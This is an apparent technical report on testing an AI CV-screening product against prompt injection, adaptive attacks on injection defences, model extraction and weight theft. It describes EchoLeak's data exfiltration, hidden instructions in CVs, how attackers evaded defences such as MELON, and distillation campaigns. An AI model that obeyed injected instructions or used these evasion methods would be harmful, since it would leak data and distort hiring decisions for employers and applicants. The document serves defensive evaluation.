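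Prompt injection flaws can be tracked in the same system as other software flaws. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, sending the text to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no affected customers.

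EchoLeak fitted the system well because it had a clear victim and leaked data, and because much of the attack went through ordinary software. The filter for outgoing links missed links written in one format, and the page's list of permitted addresses included a Microsoft service that would forward the request. A penetration tester could have found either weakness. In the CV-screening product, the applicant's trick leaks no data and works only through the score, which the model is supposed to produce.

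### Published defences against adaptive attacks

A vendor might reply that its product has a defence against prompt injection, with a published attack success rate near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve such defences. They objected that developers usually evaluate a defence with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program not designed for that defence, so they used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested.

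Most of the researchers' attacks follow a loop. A language model proposes a piece of text, the researchers run it against the defended system, and a scoring program rates how close it came to the attacker's goal. The best candidates and the system's responses go back to the language model, which proposes improvements. In one version, the researchers also retrained the attacking model on its successes. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

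| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted text, or adds a protective passage | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
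| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

By contrast, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test set, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attack gains from being adapted to a defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, the material must be causing them, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this mechanism. When the researchers described the mechanism to the attacking model, it soon wrote texts that triggered no malicious actions when the task was a summary, and the success rate rose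 to 95%.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Together, the participants beat every challenge. On a subset where both methods could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Most individual submissions failed, however. The contest paired the MELON defense with six models, and at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against it on any one model.

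These results have limits. Some of the defences (RPO and Circuit Breakers) are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful information, which is a different problem from a manipulated CV. The researchers tested each defence on its original test set, so rates of 71% for one and 95% for another do not show which is better. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and often gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas a job applicant normally learns only whether an invitation arrives.

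That last difference is smaller than it looks, since an applicant can practise on the public base model, and a firm that coaches applicants might obtain the product itself. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which would include white text copied from a web page. However, their study shows that a vendor's low attack success rate is not reliable if the vendor measured it using a fixed list of attacks. A laboratory's failure to break a defence also does not prove that the defence is sound.

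### Public competitions and current success rates

Two larger competitions tested AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through other software. Both ran on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Zou and colleagues (2025) report the earlier one in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the later one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

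| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March and April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models and scenarios | 22 and 44 | 13 and 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

Participants in the earlier competition tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical record. They attacked either directly, in conversation, or indirectly, through material the agent would read. An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and human experts heard appeals. Every model broke every type of rule at some point. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The scenarios for the two were not matched, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the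 gap is worrying for a product whose sole purpose is to read documents from strangers. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

These success rates depend heavily on the denominator. In the same competition, about 12.7% of sessions succeeded but only about 3.4% of attempts, because participants often tried several times in one session. When Zou and colleagues replayed the best attacks, a single query broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. A vendor that quotes a success rate should therefore say whether it is per attempt, session or goal, and how many tries the attacker had.

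In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. This condition suits the CV case, where a recruiter sees a score and a plausible summary. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

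The researchers describe their results as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. The participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages outsiders rarely have. However, the participants could not adapt mid-conversation.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but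 adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Such figures go out of date quickly because attackers and models both change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan now repeats its competition every few months and has added a three-week contest against agents set up the way companies deploy them.

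None of these rates applies to the CV-screening product. Its vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that fine-tuning can weaken protective training. The competitions also measured whether an agent took a forbidden action. Getting the model to raise a CV's score from six to eight may be easier, because the model has no reason to refuse to give an eight.

### When "certified" means a mathematical guarantee

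A vendor may also describe a model as "certifiably robust". The term comes from machine learning research, where a certified prediction comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter it. It does not mean that a certification body has assessed the model. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight robustness guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

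The method wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. To classify a picture, the program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ an upper bound for the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius

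R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The proof requires no knowledge of the attack and no assumptions about how the classifier works inside. A small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the altered cloud overlaps with the original and the votes can't shift far.

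Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and at most 10% "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker who spread an alteration of that size evenly over a picture with 150,528 values could change each value by about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. If a sticker covered 20 by 20 pixels and changed every value under it by 0.5, the alteration would have a length of about 17, or about 27 times the radius, so the guarantee would not cover it.

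To provide this guarantee, the classifier must work on noisy pictures, which lowers its accuracy, and the program must run it thousands of times to estimate p₁. Because p₁ is an estimate, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of the test pictures against alterations of length up to 0.5. Each guarantee applies only to a single picture, so it does not cover the product as a whole.

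The method of adding random noise to an image does not carry over to a CV, because a program can add a little noise to a brightness value but not to the word "nurse". Versions for text delete or replace words at random and guarantee that the result stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a limited number of words. These can be useful where an attacker starts from someone else's text and must stay close to it. An applicant writes the entire CV, so there is no original to compare it with and no reason to change only a few words. Random deletions heavy enough to remove a hidden paragraph would also remove the applicant's qualifications.

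### Limiting the harm when the model is fooled

The evidence so far looks discouraging, but a system can be safe even if its model is not. David C recommends focusing on safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He cites a rule from a public discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An applicant cannot delete records or send emails from the employer's account, so a model reading the applicant's CV should not be able to either.

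*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zürich, describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted documents but cannot take any action. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks a written policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in an email. A malicious document can't add steps to the program because the model that writes the program never receives the document.

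On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. That is a moderate reduction for a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks. Someone also has to write the policies for each application. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the twelve defences they tested, so the case for its protection rests more on the argument about its structure than on results from adversarial tests.

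Like CaMeL, StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. StruQ, one of the defences that failed, trains the model to respect the separation, and the adaptive attack got past it by imitating the trusted part. CaMeL enforces the separation in code outside the model, which makes it more like the parameterised query.

Yet this approach leaves a gap in the CV-screening product. CaMeL protects actions and the flow of data, but its developers do not claim that it stops a document from distorting a summary of itself, and a score is a very short summary. Even if the vendor removed all the model's permissions, an applicant could still manipulate it into returning a nine, because the product needs the model to return a score.

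The vendor can also narrow the gap by scoring each CV in a separate prompt, so that applicants can improve their own result but not damage a rival's. Another option is to have the model extract facts into fixed fields, such as years of experience and qualifications, and let ordinary code calculate the score from them. An injected instruction could then only falsify a field, which a recruiter can check against the CV. But this makes the ranking less sensitive to anything that does not fit a field, which some employers would consider a serious loss.

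Hidden text is simpler to deal with. The file reader can render the CV as an image, as a recruiter would see it, then extract the text from that image and pass only that text to the model. This removes white type on a white page. An instruction in black type still gets through, but it is riskier to use because a recruiter who opens the CV can see it.

### Testing the product with doctored CVs

To test the CV-screening product, a laboratory needs a set of realistic CVs that the product ranks too low for an interview, along with stronger ones to compete with them. It should count an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal, such as getting a weak CV onto the shortlist, because a higher score that still leaves the applicant in ninetieth place does no harm. The testers then make several versions of each weak CV and run every version through the whole product, from file reader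 to ranking.

| Version of the CV | What a rise in the ranking would suggest |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, scored many times | Ordinary variation in the model's output |
| Irrelevant hidden text | Sensitivity to length or to stray text, such as leftovers from a template |
| Hidden list of the job's requirements | Keyword stuffing, which would also work on a simple program |
| Hidden instruction | Prompt injection |
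| Same instruction in visible type | Prompt injection that does not depend on concealment |
| Reworded, with the same facts and no instruction | An adversarial example |

Comparing versions of the CVs matters more than any single result. If a hidden instruction lifts 30 of 100 weak CVs onto the shortlist and irrelevant hidden text lifts 4, most of the effect comes from the instruction. If both lift about 30, something other than the instruction is causing the effect, and a filter for instructions would not help. Tests should also vary how the text is hidden, using tiny type, text behind an image, the file's description fields, and characters that do not appear on the screen.

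After trying prepared texts, the testers should receive the vendor's fixed instructions, a description of every filter and enough queries to refine their attempts. They should include people as well as an automated search. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes earns a high score without achieving the real goal, so a person should check its apparent successes. A separate trial should imitate an ordinary applicant, who can practise only on the public base model and then gets one submission. The employer can compare the two results to see how much of the product's resistance depends on secrecy. Before testing begins, the laboratory must also decide how many CVs to use and what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

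Another test requires no skill in attacking models. The testers replace the model with a small program that returns the worst outputs they can think of, such as a perfect score, an impossible score of 1,000, a summary containing a script or a link, or a request to open another applicant's file. They then check how the rest of the product responds. It should reject the score of 1,000, display the script as harmless text and refuse to open the file. A conventional laboratory could run this test now and get the same result every time. The perfect score would still pass all the checks, because it looks the same as an excellent applicant's score.

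## Checking protection against model extraction and weight theft

Someone who cannot corrupt the CV-screening model may still be able to copy it, either through permitted queries (model extraction) or by taking the stored parameters (weight theft). A sound login offers little protection against extraction, because the attacker already has an account. Weight theft requires getting past a login, an encryption key or a locked door, which conventional evaluators have plenty of experience testing.

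OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which operators manipulated their conversations with the models to obtain reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. The ordinary security held; the operators did not break any encryption or compromise a database.

If someone copied the CV model, the vendor would lose its investment, but the employer could be harmed too. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) points out that someone who copies a search engine's ranking model can use the copy to write passages that the original will also rank highly. A firm that coaches job applicants could similarly use a copy of the CV model to write CVs that the original will rate highly.

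### Copying a model by training on its outputs

The usual method of extraction is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The attacker sends the target model a large number of inputs, records the answers, and fine-tunes their own model on the pairs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distillation becomes an attack when the target's owner has forbidden it.

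*Can't Hide Behind the API* applied model extraction to commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. The researchers bought outputs from OpenAI's and Cohere's models and trained small public models to imitate those models accurately at low cost.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes between attackers who want accuracy, meaning a copy that does the job as well as the original, and those who want fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same output for every input. A rival vendor would need only accuracy, since its model could pick equally good candidates while disagreeing with the original about particular people. The coaching firm needs fidelity, at least for CVs near the shortlist, because it wants to know what the original will do with a given text.

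### Recovering parameters directly

Carlini and colleagues pursued fidelity by calculating some of the target's real parameters. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a table of parameters W to give one score for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, and z is the list of l scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. In LLaMA 65B, an openly available model, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192.

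Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. If an attacker collects the scores for more than h different prompts, the later lists are combinations of the earlier ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, counts the independent directions in the lists, which gives h. In a test on an open model with an internal list of 2,048 numbers, the count rose with each query and stopped at about 2,048. The same calculation also gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

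Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise any token's score. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its older models for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on a version of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000 in queries, but did not carry it out.

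*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement from the original paper. The model scales its internal numbers to lie on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection of W unknown.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. In LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model. Carlini and colleagues also left open whether direct recovery was a greater threat than distillation. The large campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 relied on distillation.

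### Copying on an industrial scale

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) gives these counts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
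|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Reasoning is valuable training material because it shows a model how to reach an answer. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, which a busy legitimate developer might also send.

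Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. In the February campaigns, it found shared payment methods, synchronised timing, related network addresses, and many variations of the same prompt aimed at one narrow skill. Each of these prompts looks harmless on its own. Some operators mixed their requests with unrelated customers' traffic, and one reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic moved to a second group.

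A joint advisory on these campaigns from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names most of the same companies. It recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with enterprise-scale usage. It also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but if a CV-screening service did this to an employer it wrongly suspected, it would rank real applicants incorrectly.

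In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to the amount of Claude's reasoning extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). One measure, explained in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation and sending it back with Claude's encrypted reasoning attached. Copiers had used such edits to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Some legitimate developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them, and have had to change their software.

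These figures show that copying models through queries is common and that a determined provider can make it harder. However, they come from the provider's own monitoring, so they leave out any campaign it missed. They also cover the number of exchanges but not the quality of the resulting copies, so the CV vendor cannot use them to estimate how many queries it would take to copy its model.

### Testing resistance to extraction

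To find that out, a laboratory has to try copying the model. The testers write or collect a large set of CVs, submit them through an ordinary recruiter's account, and train a copy on the scores. They repeat this with limits of, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. Each time, they test the copy and the original on CVs that weren't used to train either model, and record how often the two agree on the score and on who makes the shortlist.

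The comparison should start from zero queries. Anyone can download the vendor's base model and use it to score CVs, and its shortlist may already overlap considerably with the product's. If the base model's shortlist matches 60% of the product's, and the shortlist from a copy trained on 10,000 queries matches 65%, the attacker has gained little. A rise from 60% to 95% would mean that most of the vendor's fine-tuning had leaked.

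The testers should also vary what the product returns. A whole-number score reveals less per query than a score with two decimal places, and a written summary reveals more than either. If the software exposes token probabilities through a forgotten debugging page, the testers should also try the method of Carlini and colleagues.

The results can then help set a rate limit. Suppose a useful copy takes 10,000 queries and the product allows each account 200 a day. Copying the model would take 50 days with one account but only two with 25. A limit per account is a weak defence if an attacker can easily open more accounts. A limit for all accounts combined would need a central record of everyone's queries, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such records can create serious privacy risks.

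Detection needs a separate trial. One team copies the model through many accounts with different names, network addresses and payment details, mixed with normal traffic, while the staff who monitor the service go about their usual work. The laboratory records how many queries the team completed before anyone noticed and how many of the accounts the staff found. It should also count false alarms, since an employer that receives thousands of applications for a popular job in a week will look rather like a copier. The copying team should know how the detector works in at least one round. Carlini and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past such detectors.

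### Leakage of training data

Queries can also reveal a model's training data, and Smith and Ingram describe two attacks that do this. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs the data. Researchers have recovered recognisable faces from facial recognition models this way.

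The CV vendor fine-tuned its model on real applications, so either attack could expose someone who applied for a job and was rejected. A laboratory can check whether testers can tell applications in the fine-tuning data from similar ones outside it better than chance. It can also give the model the first half of an old CV and see whether the model reproduces the rest. Before the next round of fine-tuning, the vendor could add a few invented applications with made-up telephone numbers to the data. If anyone can later get the model to produce those numbers, real details are probably at risk too.

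### RAND's security levels

The most widely used framework for weight theft comes from the report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, and looked for evidence that each method of attack had worked against real systems. They arrived at 38 attack routes, which the law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* groups into the report's nine categories. The report also defines five security levels according to the attacker that the defences could probably stop:

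| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

The RAND levels are benchmarks for an organisation, not certification grades. Like the Common Criteria's attack potential, they start from the attacker's resources. But a Common Criteria evaluation scores attacks on one product, while a RAND level also depends on the organisation's building, staff and suppliers.

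Two publications extended the framework in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the know-how behind a model and keeps the original levels for weights. An organisation is meant to protect its weights to a suitable level first and then add measures for know-how, which can leak in a conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into draft requirements, based on an assumed attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The requirements keep the most valuable models on a network with no outside connection and limit how fast any data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

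In the EU, the nearest equivalent is the security part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and this part covers only the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include outside criminals and insiders, which makes it close to RAND's SL3. For unreleased weights, the measures include a register of every place that stores a copy, encryption in storage and in transit, strict limits on who and what can read the weights, and protection while the model runs. Signatories also commit to checks against insider threats and to independent security reviews.

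The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. RAND likewise leaves openly released models out of its framework, because there is no point in guarding one copy of a public file. The CV vendor's base model is openly released. Its fine-tuned version is not, but the code was not really written for companies like this vendor, so neither document requires the vendor to do anything.

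### Which certificates bear on which route

Ordinary security certifications are more relevant to weight theft than to any other attack in NIST's taxonomy or Article 15, because most ways of stealing weights would be familiar to someone protecting a customer database.

| Route to the weights | Example | Certificate that may help | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | An unpatched flaw in the web server | Common Criteria | Components outside the target of evaluation |
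| Misusing a login | A stolen administrator password | Common Criteria for the login; ISO/IEC 27001 for managing accounts | An administrator who is entitled to log in |
| Reading stored or transmitted data | A stolen backup | FIPS 140-3 for the encryption module | Weights that the software never encrypts |
| Physical access | A removed disk, or a probe on the memory | FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria for the chip that holds the keys | Memory outside that chip |
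| Suppliers | A tampered update | ISO/IEC 27001; the Common Criteria life-cycle checks | Suppliers outside the scope |
| People | A bribed engineer | ISO/IEC 27001; SOC 2 | The customer's own staff |
| Queries | Distillation | None of these as a matter of course | The whole route |

The question of scope that applied to the scores also applies here. The CV vendor's security target says the software encrypts stored CVs, but it doesn't list the file containing the model's weights. Copying that file from a stolen backup would therefore not violate any certified claim. Adding the weights to the list of assets is a small change, and a conventional laboratory could evaluate the new claim with its existing skills.

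### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption in storage does not protect weights in use, because the computer must decrypt them first. Anyone who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor reserves a protected area of memory, encrypts its contents, and blocks access by every program outside it, including the operating system.

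An AI vendor could send customers the weights in encrypted form. When the software starts, the processor produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the processor and the code in the protected area. The vendor's key server checks the signature and the code, and sends the decryption key only if both are correct. The weights are then readable only inside the protected area.

Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to the machine can forge the signature this protection depends on. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They put a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, they could recognise repeated values and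 work out secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass the vendor's check. The team showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Battering RAM, another attack from the same autumn, targeted servers with an older type of memory, using a device that cost about $50.

The cipher itself was not at fault in TEE.fail, so a certificate confirming that a manufacturer had implemented it correctly could have been accurate. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to withstand physical attacks on memory. Thiergart and colleagues say the same of commercial AI chips in general, and add that the memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the main processor's protection. Confidential computing is still useful against network intruders and against a cloud company's curious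 administrator who has no access to the machine room. A buyer who reads "hardware-protected" in a brochure should ask whether the evaluation included attackers with physical access to the machine.

### How long a copy takes through a limited connection

Thiergart and colleagues also propose a simpler defence, which is to restrict the outgoing connection with hardware so that copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. It works even if nobody notices the theft. The time in seconds is

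T = 8S / B

where S is the size of the model in bytes and B the limit in bits per second. A model with 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which is in the range RAND gives for leading models. One with 8 billion parameters, a plausible size for the CV product, takes up 16 gigabytes. The last column is for a 100-megabyte file, which will matter shortly.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 16 gigabytes | 100 megabytes |
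|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 21 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 36 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 days | 2.2 hours |

These times assume that the thief uses the connection's full capacity without interruption. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to hide in normal traffic needs ten times as long. Converting the weights from 16 bits each to 4 before copying them cuts the time to a quarter, usually with a modest loss of quality.

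By the same formula, an owner who wants copying a 2-terabyte model to take a year would set B at about 500 kilobits per second. That limit allows roughly 16,000 tokens of text per second, which may be enough for a research group but not for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

The CV product's outputs are small. If an employer screens 2,000 CVs a day and each result takes 2 kilobytes, the average flow is under 0.4 kilobits per second. A limit of 10 kilobits per second would be ample for this traffic, and copying 16 gigabytes at that rate would take 148 days.

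However, the thief may not need all 16 gigabytes. Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on file. If the CV vendor did this with a public model, the thief could download that model and steal only the add-on. A 100-megabyte file would get through the 10-kilobit-per-second limit in 22 hours. The vendor can't calculate a safe limit from the size of the whole model when most of it is already public.

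### Weights on the customer's server

The defences described so far mostly depend on the model's owner controlling the machine. The CV vendor does not, since each employer installs the software on its own server. The employer's IT staff can copy the model file, take a snapshot of the memory, remove the limit on outgoing data, or carry the disk out of the building. A rival could get the same access by buying a licence.

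Conventional evaluation usually assumes that administrators are trusted. The vendor's certificate covers the protection of CVs from people who are not authorized to read them, and the administrator is authorized by design. Claiming that the software also protects the weights from the administrator would be different and much harder to support. Confidential computing is the obvious technical means, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to the hardware, as the employer has, can compromise it.

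Extraction is also harder to detect. An AI company can compare accounts because all queries pass through its own servers. Here the queries stay with the employer, who could disconnect the server from the internet and score large numbers of invented CVs. The audit log would record this, but the employer's administrators would see the log and the vendor would not.

The vendor could keep the weights out of customers' hands by hosting the model itself. The tests of query budgets and coordinated accounts would then apply in full, but employers would have to send applicants' personal data to the vendor, which some bought this product to avoid. If the model stays on customers' servers, the vendor can encrypt the file, forbid copying in the contract, and give each customer a slightly different version to trace leaks. These steps deter an ordinary business customer but would not stop a determined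 thief.

A laboratory can still test whether the weights are protected against less determined attackers. It should list every copy of the weights, including backups and converted versions, and try to take each one with the access of a recruiter, an intruder on the employer's network and an administrator. If the recruiter or the intruder succeeds, that is an ordinary security flaw and the vendor should fix it. If only the administrator succeeds, the vendor has to decide whether to accept that risk.

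The employer should assume that somebody outside already has the weights, because it cannot check how well the vendor's other customers guard their servers, and one careless customer could let the weights leak. The tests with doctored CVs should therefore include a round in which the testers can practise on the product's exact model file, since a coaching firm might have it too.

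## Adding attacks on machine learning to a Common Criteria evaluation

Even if the CV vendor ran every test described so far, its certificate would stay the same, because its security target makes no claim that the results could confirm or refute. The vendor can add such a claim, since the Common Criteria let it name any asset and any threat in its security target. They also provide a catalogue of functional requirements to counter the threats. If nothing in the catalogue fits, the vendor may write an "extended component", a new requirement in the standard's format. It must be measurable and objective, so that an evaluator can show whether the product meets it.

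### Writing the attacks into the security target

The vendor would start with the assets. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2023) sorts weaknesses and controls by the asset they concern, across the whole life cycle, and the same method works for a security target. For the CV-screening product, the new entries might be these:

| Asset | What needs protecting | Threat |
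|---|---|---|
| Base model, as downloaded | Integrity | Its publisher, or someone who altered a copy, has planted a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning data | Integrity, confidentiality | A data supplier plants examples; a user recovers past applicants' details |
| Finished model file | Integrity, confidentiality | An intruder replaces or copies the file; a recruiter's account extracts the model |
| Instructions and selection criteria | Integrity | An employee with editing rights favours one applicant |
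| Ranking | Integrity | An applicant manipulates it through a CV |

The ranking is easy to leave out because it is not a file that anyone can steal, but it is the asset an employer cares about most. A threat against it could read:

> T.CV_INSTRUCTION: An applicant who has no account on the product adds to a CV visible or invisible text that gives no information about the applicant. The product then shortlists the CV, which it would not have done without the added text.

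This threat statement includes an agent, an action and an asset, as the standard requires. Because of the comparison in the last sentence, the laboratory does not have to decide which applicants deserve an interview. The threat does not cover a CV that someone has reworded throughout, which has no added text to remove, so that attack needs its own entry.

No standard requirement answers this threat, so the vendor would have to write an extended component, for example:

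> FAI_INF_EXT.1 Limited influence of added text: If a submitted document would not be shortlisted, and someone adds text to it that gives no information relevant to the selection criteria, the product shall shortlist the altered document in no more than [assignment: percentage] of cases. This limit shall hold against an attacker with [assignment: knowledge of the product] and [assignment: number of attempts].

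In the standard, an "assignment" is a blank that the security target's author fills in. The last two blanks stop a vendor from reporting a low rate against an attacker who knows nothing and tries once.

Evaluators also need instructions. ISO/IEC 18045 divides each assurance component into work units, which are the individual steps that an evaluator completes and records. If no work unit mentions models, two laboratories could test the sample requirement in quite different ways and both would have followed the methodology. The additions could be short:

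| Part of the evaluation | Additional work |
|---|---|
| Design documents | Check that they identify the base model, each round of training and every route by which text reaches the model |
| Life cycle | Trace the base model and the data to their sources; confirm that the tested model file is the one the vendor ships |
| Functional testing | Score a fixed set of CVs with and without added text, repeat, and calculate the rate |
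| Vulnerability analysis | Write new texts, using the knowledge and number of attempts in the requirement, and measure the rate again |

### The precedent of biometric products

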